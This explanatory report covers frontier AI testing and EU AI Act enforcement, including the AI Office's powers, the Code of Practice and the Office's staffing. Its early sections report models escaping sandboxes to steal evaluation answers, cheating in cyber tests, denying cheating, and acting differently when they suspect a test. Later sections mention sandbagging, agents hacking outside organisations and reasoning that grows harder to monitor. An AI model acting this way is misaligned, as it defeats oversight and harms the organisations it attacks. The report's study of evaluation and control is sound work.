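Cutting the internet connection is an obvious precaution that is hard to carry out completely, because machines testing a hosted model need at least one route to its provider, and agents need copies of any software they would otherwise download. The body also cannot assume that a sandbox will hold. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also from 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found new paths to the internet and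 ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program). A new body would have to repeat such exercises as models improve.

A testing body with poor containment could also lose its access to models. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and after July other providers have good reason to do the same.

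### Cheating

A model can break containment in order to cheat on a test. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent, so a model can cheat because it misunderstood the rules. In a hacking test, for example, a model may break into the target but not into the machine that runs the test. Models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer.

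AISI found attempts to cheat in all its cyber capability evaluations. It used another AI model to review the runs, of which there were 475 for each of five models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a rate of 7.8%, or about 37 runs, for Claude Mythos Preview. The reviewing model misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that this behaviour depends heavily on training methods, not just ability.

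These figures count attempts, many of which fail. But if all of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded and nobody had noticed, they could have raised its success rate by up to 14 percentage points, enough to change which of two similar models ranks higher.

AISI has people read the transcripts to protect its published scores from cheating. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in a result it has reported. That assurance depends on reviewers recognising shortcuts the task's designers did not foresee, which AISI expects to get harder as models improve.

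Quicker ways to detect cheating are unreliable. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Careful review takes time that a tester may not have before a release, but a result can be worthless without it. For example, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

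### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested can mislead the tester in either direction. It may behave better than in ordinary use because it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, or worse because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody could get hurt.

Models that suspect they are being tested may behave better or worse than they would in real use, and there is evidence of both. Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not attack in the replays of the July incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often showed suspicion that its alignment was being tested. Models that suspected this generally held back. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The roughly 30% rate of harmful actions could therefore overstate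 how often they would act this way against a real target.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models have actually improved. Anthropic credits better training and has some evidence, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. AISI's explanation, that models have become better at spotting tests, is compatible with this, and neither organisation has separated the two effects.

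Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of the cases in which it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found unwritten suspicion in Mythos Preview far more often than written suspicion. If the same is true of the models in AISI's experiments, even those that wrote nothing about a test may have behaved differently because they suspected one.

Better containment can make test results harder to trust. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested its conduct in a fully simulated setting, where another AI model invented the responses of every computer and person. In that test, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But when AISI's researchers later put Astra through the replays of the July incident, it recognised the simulation so often that they left its results out. Invented responses also can't establish whether an attack would work on a real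 machine, so full simulation suits tests of conduct better than tests of hacking ability.

Evaluators have several partial remedies. They replay records of real incidents, which look more natural than scenarios written for a test, and change one piece of evidence at a time to see what affects the model's choice. They compare what a model does with what it says in a separate conversation. They also count how often it mentions a test and check whether it behaves differently when it does. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, and Anthropic has added to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution.

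Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's bad behavior as important evidence even if the model first said it was in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 said much the same thing while it was dealing with real people.

### Can such results support a release decision?

There are strong reasons not to rely on test results. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, a weak setup can make it look less capable, and a model that detects the test can hide bad behavior. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Testers can always miss the combination of circumstances that leads a model to misbehave.

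The usual reply is that a test still gives a lower bound on ability. If a model completes an attack within the rules and a reviewer confirms it, then the model can do it, whatever else the test missed. More computing time, a better harness, or the discovery that the model was "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) can only raise the bound. Undetected cheating is the main reason the bound could be too high, so transcript review is worth the effort.

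The reply is right about ability, but a lower bound can only justify delaying a release or strengthening the safeguards. To justify going ahead on grounds of inability, a government needs some assurance that the model's ability stays below a dangerous level. Testers can sometimes offer this when a model fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one, because better elicitation is then unlikely to close the gap. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking. These arguments get weaker as models approach the dangerous level, and they fail if the model is sandbagging.

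The lower bound is less useful for conduct. An attack in a simulation is evidence that a model will attack under some conditions, but the rate of attacks may not be the same in real use. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

The tests can still inform release decisions, which can also rest on other evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only during monitored use inside Anthropic. It argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that control should depend mainly on gradual release, live monitoring, incident response and repeated authorisation.

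That plan is sensible for hosted models but offers little for open-weight ones. It also requires working monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release testing, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

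## What must be tested before release under EU law, and by whom?

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that provides an advanced general-purpose model must evaluate it. The company needs no licence to release the model, and no public body has to test it first. The AI Office enforces the duty to evaluate, and the voluntary Code of Practice provides most of the detail about how to test.

### Which models the testing duty covers

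Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties under the Act. Article 53 covers technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must test for large-scale dangers.

A model falls into this group under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic sums that a computer performs. For the main training run, engineers commonly estimate the number like this:

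operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well over the threshold. A model with 70 billion weights trained on the same text would need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold. But the law also counts operations used for later training and for producing artificial training data, so the smaller model could still exceed it.

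The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include the model's number of users, its access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. Such designations matter more as companies learn to build more capable models with less computing. They also depend on someone having measured what the smaller model can do.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive long before the model is finished. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The provider does not have to wait for a reply before it launches. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, as the law firm Taylor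 Wessing notes.

The rules apply wherever the provider is based. Publishing a model's weights for free also counts as placing it on the market if the company does so in the course of its business. A company that keeps a model out of the EU entirely has no such duties for that model.

### What Article 55 requires

*Article 55* gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

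The European Commission's July press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market. The sentence doesn't name the evaluator, but Article 55 puts the duty on the provider rather than the Commission.

Article 55 sets no deadline for the evaluation. The timing comes from recital 114, a passage in the Act's preamble, which says providers should evaluate their models "in particular prior to" first placing them on the market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. The Commission's reading is still reasonable, because a provider has to comply with Article 55 from the day of release and could hardly do so without testing the model first.

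The same recital allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a provider could meet the Act's own requirements using only its staff. The provider also decides when its model is ready for release. The Act does not require anything like the marketing authorisation that a drug company needs before it sells a medicine, but the AI Office can act against the provider if the decision to release breaks the rules.

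A company that follows neither the Code of Practice nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply with Article 55. Only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Following the code is useful evidence of compliance, but the code's own list of objectives states that it is not conclusive.

### How the Code of Practice works

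Independent experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which appeared in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models.

A signatory first writes a Framework, which explains how it will judge and reduce risks. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, the company defines tiers based on measurable levels of the model's ability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards that each tier would require.

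Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities. Otherwise they must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is a rule against unsafe release, but each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Companies also make choices within the tests that can change the results. Martino Lena writes that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, reasoning that the model was able to help but unwilling. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the model's ability than to understate it. The code requires testing teams to look for refusals that make a model seem less capable, but it has no common rule for scoring them, so two signatories could report different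 scores for similar behaviour.

The code is more demanding about the quality of the testing. Testers must be at least as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might realistically misuse it, and must test it with the kinds of tools that customers will give it. They must guard against sandbagging and check how well the safeguards hold up against jailbreaks and retraining. They must also do open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks can miss unexpected behaviour.

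Both internal and external testers must get "adequate" access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Testers must also get enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to fix broken tests. The 20 business days mentioned earlier cover everything from designing or adapting a test to analysing its results. They are an example of adequate time, not a minimum, so a signatory that allowed two weeks would not automatically break the code, but would have to explain why that was enough.

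### What the AI Office receives, and when

The table combines the Act's deadline for notification with the code's deadlines for a new model.

| When | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or learning that it will | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Approve the Framework internally |
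| Within five business days of approving it | Give the AI Office the full Framework |
| Before release | Complete the full risk assessment, including the evaluations |
| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| Up to 15 business days later, in some cases | Deliver a delayed Model Report |
| At least every six months after that | Update the report, if the model is among the company's most capable |

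The Model Report is the main record of the tests. It must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how testers ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited, to address the problem of companies reporting only the safer-looking result. The company must justify its decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It may redact the report only where national security law requires this.

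The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss cheating. At the 14.1% rate of cheating attempts mentioned earlier for GPT-5.4, the chance that five random transcripts contain no attempt is (1 − 0.141)<sup>5</sup>, or about 47%. The Office can ask for more samples, and the company must hand over any transcript that materially affects its understanding of a risk, but this duty only helps expose cheating that the company has noticed.

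The code does not give the Office a set period to read the report before launch. A company meets the deadline if it delivers the report on the morning of release. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim version without delay.

The interim version must contain the company's reasons for proceeding and information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The company can leave the detailed evaluation results and the external testers' reports for the full version. The Office may therefore see most of the evidence three weeks after the public gets the model, which is too late to stop the weights of an open-weight model from spreading.

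If a company deliberately changes a released model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, for example by giving the model powerful new tools, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the change.

### When outsiders must test the model

The code goes further than the Act on external evaluation. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and good information security. They must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

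These evaluators don't have to be public bodies or come from the EU, so a company could use a private evaluator such as METR, or a foreign government institute that meets the criteria. The Decoder reported that the code's first draft named the AI Office and suitable third parties as possible testers before deployment. The final appendix does not mention the Office as a tester.

A signatory can skip external evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous.

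The exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But any model placed on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if it never went through the code's full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model can become a reference once it has completed the code's process. In principle, a company could compare each release with the one before, and minor increases in risk could add up to a substantial one. The code's requirement for a safety margin limits this build-up, but the company does the comparison itself.

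The second exception applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It can then release the model without an outside test, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Under Measure 7.4, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report that includes any available reports from its external evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used no external evaluators, it must explain which exception applied. The Office can challenge these explanations, but it may not receive them until after release.

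### Which companies signed

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Microsoft and IBM also signed (Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers testing.

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricts innovation, and Christoph still listed Meta as a non-signatory in May 2026. The company remains subject to the Act. Non-signatories have to explain their own methods to the Commission and can expect more requests for information, while signatories benefit from what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "increased trust". Companies outside the code have not committed to using external evaluators, and the Act alone does not clearly require them to.

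### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91, the AI Office can request a provider's technical documentation, test records and any other information needed to check compliance. This is the least intrusive of the powers it gained in August.

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, "in particular" after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The words "in particular" mean that the Office does not have to wait for the panel.

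The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first about its internal tests and safeguards.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August. They allow much deeper access than a programming interface provides. The European Commission can request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially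 impede the evaluation.

This is much more than the voluntary testers described earlier have usually received. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies.

The same rules cover the choice of experts. The Commission can hold an open call, keep a standing list, use public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict approach would leave few candidates, because people with recent experience of testing frontier models often got it by working with the companies.

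If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the provider to comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The quality of the Office's testing therefore affects what the Commission can lawfully require. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

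Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Article 101(1) applies the same 3% limit to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for those failures. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond in writing.

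### Can the Office test a model before release?

Article 92 does not state whether the model must already be on the market. The answer depends on other parts of the Act, which support different conclusions.

Two provisions of the AI Act support the argument that it gives no power to test models before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model reaches the market, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A provider could reasonably refuse access to a model that falls outside both the Act's scope and this definition.

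Some of the Act's duties, however, would make little sense if it had no bearing on unreleased models. Providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will meet the threshold, which may be months before release, and Article 55 also covers risks that arise from a model's development. But a duty to notify the Commission about a future model does not necessarily entitle the Commission to test it.

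The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must have evidence of a risk of serious damage and find that, at first sight, the provider has broken the Act. This power could plausibly let it block a launch, for example if a provider had ignored its duty to notify.

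It is weaker support for a general power to test. "Making available" in EU law covers any supply of a model, not only the first, so the measure could mean only stopping further supply. The regulation also rests on provisions of the Act about procedures for evaluations and fines, and a provider could argue that the Commission cannot use these to give itself a new power over unreleased models.

The Office has a stronger case when a company updates its own model that is already on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life, so the Office could ask to examine the update before customers get it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

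Internal use may also count as release. A model is legally on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. A company whose engineers in an EU office use a new frontier model as a coding agent might therefore fall under Article 92 before any customer has access to the model. The argument is much weaker if the company uses the model internally only in California.

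For an entirely new model that nobody uses in the EU, the provider has the better argument under the text. Even if the Office is right about the law, timing is an obstacle, because it may receive the Framework only about a week before launch and the Model Report on launch day. It would then have to establish its grounds, consult the Board, issue a decision and give the provider time to arrange access. A compulsory test is therefore much more likely to happen after release, unless the provider cooperates early. The Act does not prevent a company from inviting the Office to test sooner.

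### The separate duty to test some AI systems

The Act makes the AI Office responsible for some tests before marketing, but these are tests of AI systems rather than the models themselves. A system is a product built around one or more models. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds an interface, tools and filters.

The new duty comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office is responsible for conformity assessments and tests of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. These are systems that require assessment by an outside body and that either run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, or form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

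The first group has several exceptions, including systems in critical infrastructure, products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and banks. On the Act's main high-risk list, only biometric uses, such as recognising people's faces or emotions, can require an outside assessment. A company that built an emotion-recognition tool on its own general-purpose model could fall under the new rule, but running on a frontier model would not by itself bring the company's chatbot under it.

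Even then, the Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, the organisations authorised to carry out conformity assessments, rather than have the Office run them. The provider pays the notified bodies' fees. The tests check whether a system complies with the rules for high-risk systems, not whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the main list of uses and by 12 months for products under existing safety laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The rules will apply to the biometric systems from 2 December 2027, so companies don't yet have to put these systems through the new tests.

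Another addition, *Article 75a*, gives the Office stronger powers to inspect the systems it supervises, which include products that companies build on their own models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, give it no right of entry. The Office can use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the Act, but this seems to allow it to use records found while inspecting a chatbot to enforce the duties on the model behind it.

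## What can the EU AI Office test itself today?

The AI Office has the legal power to test advanced models, but it doesn't yet have the staff to do much testing. It can use a hosted model as any customer does, download an open-weight one, or appoint outside specialists to run tests. So far it has relied mostly on what companies tell it. The enforcement steps reported up to early December appear to be requests for information, and no evaluation has been reported under Article 92, which lets the Office examine a model itself.

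### Staff, outside experts and computing

The unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models employed 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Some of them are presumably lawyers and policy officers who could not run a test. The unit covers four kinds of systemic risk, so an even split would leave nine people for each. Those nine would also have to read Model Reports, write information requests and prepare legal decisions.

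Five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. Christoph made a similar criticism that month and pointed out that the Digital Omnibus would add to the Office's workload by making it supervise some AI products as well as models.

The Office was already having trouble recruiting a year earlier, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article described a total of 160 staff for the whole Office as probably too few. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the compliance and safety units alone.

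Pour Demain, a policy group, separately recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, as Christoph reports. If the 36-person unit were that entire workforce today, it would have to add about 28 people a year until the end of 2030, or grow by roughly 40% a year. The real gap may be smaller, since staff in other units may count towards the total.

Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at its figure of 160, and the group campaigns for stronger enforcement, so the number is safer to treat as a recommendation than as a measured requirement. It also covers supervision in general, not just testing. If only ten of the 160 people could run an agent in a sandbox, the Office would still depend on others for most of its testing.

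Outside experts make up for some of the shortage. Mätzler says the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel to carry out evaluations, but they still need access, computers and a secure place to work. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has announced that it will lead a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the Act (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026).

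The specialists the Office hires may still lack access to the models they need to test. In the months before August, the Office and its external evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access for a formal evaluation, but it has yet to show how quickly it can use that power to get access.

The Office can test open-weight models more freely than hosted ones, because it needs no permission and can remove the safeguards itself. But it needs suitable hardware to run them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill about 20 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, and the text the model is working on needs further memory. A public body could rent that much computing. The Office needs no such hardware to test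 hosted models, but an ordinary customer account comes with the safeguards on.

None of this gives the Office access to a model before release. For that, it has to rely on the company's cooperation or on a disputed reading of its powers that would let it demand the model.

### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

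The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. This probably explains why Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) links requests to "dozens" of companies with the summer's security incidents. The safety questions seem to have gone to a smaller group.

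The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other firms' models.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was describing powers in the Act, not announcing a decision to use them.

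Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

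The October reports may concern the August letters rather than a new round of requests, because Virkkunen described requests on the same subjects as in August, namely security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act excludes testing before release, which gives the companies an argument that it does not, but that argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale.

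The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Prompted by other people's tests, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As Martino Lena points out, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable.

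The Office could have started an Article 92 evaluation without announcing it. It would have had to consult the AI Board first, and Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions no such consultation. This is only weak evidence that no evaluation had started, because the Commission could have consulted the Board in writing or kept the discussion confidential. Uuk also describes an open letter from Pour Demain and two other groups urging the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories evidently did not think the Office had already taken those steps.

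Four months of letters is not unusually slow for the Commission. When it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened formal proceedings against X within months, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year, as Christoph notes. However, it had more staff enforcing that law, and they had years of experience in competition cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work on AI.

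### Scoring the companies' outside testers

The Code of Practice lets companies choose their own external evaluators, so the Office needs a way to judge how much weight to give their findings. It is developing a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July, attended by experts from 19 organisations, and published a report on 21 October.

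The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* sets out the main criteria for evaluators. They should know the field in question, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked the Office to clarify the scoring and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office presents these requirements as its current view, which may change as methods develop.

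Independence is hard to score because even an evaluator that accepts no payment may need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model. The Office also chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so it will presumably score some of the organisations that commented on its criteria. That is difficult to avoid in such a small field.

The Office also has to decide how strict to be about who counts as a qualified evaluator. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own staff. A low standard would let companies satisfy the code with a friendly or inexperienced evaluator, while a high one could let more companies use the code's exception for those that find no qualified evaluator. A graded score may work better than a pass mark, since the Office could accept a less experienced evaluator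 and give the findings less weight.

An evaluator with a good score could still run an unreliable test, so the Office would also need to consider the access, time and computing budget in each case. It asked questions about evaluators' access in August, which suggests that it is already looking at that factor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In January 2027 the Office will hold another online workshop, on embedded evaluation. GovAI has proposed this approach, which would give outside assessors long-term access similar to an employee's. The European Commission published its *Call for participants* on 27 November.

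Embedded evaluators could read records of past incidents and check whether monitoring works in practice. The Office asks whether they should also get advance notice of new training methods. This notice could be very important, because a change in training can make a model's reasoning harder to read months before anyone outside the company sees the model.

The call for participants leaves most of the arrangement open:

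- Would evaluators stay continuously, for a fixed term, or visit periodically?
- Who would settle a dispute if they wanted to widen their investigation and the company objected?
- Could they publish what access the company had refused, and for how long could the company delay or redact a report?
- Should the Office or somebody else grade them, and how should it count earlier work that confidentiality agreements keep secret?

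The Office also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and of rotating individual evaluators, which would address a weakness of the method. An evaluator who works beside a company's engineers for a year learns things that no visitor could, but may also come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there.

The workshop could have legal consequences, even though the Code of Practice does not currently require embedded evaluation. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and the Office says it wants expert opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations". If the Office decided that embedded evaluation was the state of the art for some risks, it could argue that Article 55 already requires it for those risks. The Office has not made that argument, and providers would probably contest it.

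Until then, developers decide whether to give access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators only a few days after it had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release. A regulator can welcome the commitment, but it had no control over either decision.

Hungary wants to go much further. In October its government circulated an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team would join companies' work during development and testing and assess the risks. It could slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous. The science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels on 1 December, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. He argued that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that governments have to take over such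 initiatives.

Hungary's team could halt a training run that looks dangerous, whereas embedded evaluators can only report it. Giving the team this power would almost certainly require new law, since the present Act largely excludes development before a model reaches the market. Most frontier companies also develop their models in the United States, where EU officials have no right to enter an office or stop a training run. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, but a company might then delay or cancel its European release.

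A team of five at each of five companies would take 25 technical experts, and the entire evaluation unit had 36 employees in July. The Office could not staff these teams today without giving up much of its other work. Hungary's paper is also an informal proposal from one member state, not a Commission plan.

### Can a regulator check tests it does not run?

The November open letter argues for an independent testing capacity so that the EU can verify companies' claims about matters such as computing use and test results. The Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained in July that "we learned of" the Hugging Face breach from a company blog. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, but either way the information came from the company.

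An honest report can also mislead a regulator that has no testers. A company may believe that its tests brought out the model's full ability when a better harness would have doubled the score. Someone who has only read about harnesses probably would not spot the weakness in the written method, though someone who has built them might.

On the other hand, regulators in many fields supervise tests without repeating them. Drug regulators, for example, mostly review trials that the manufacturer paid for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that external evaluators can help confirm that a company's methods measure the right things and that its findings are robust. Its members would naturally prefer evaluators they choose to government inspectors, but the argument has merit. Specialist firms can cover more models than 36 officials can, and companies rather than taxpayers would normally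 pay them.

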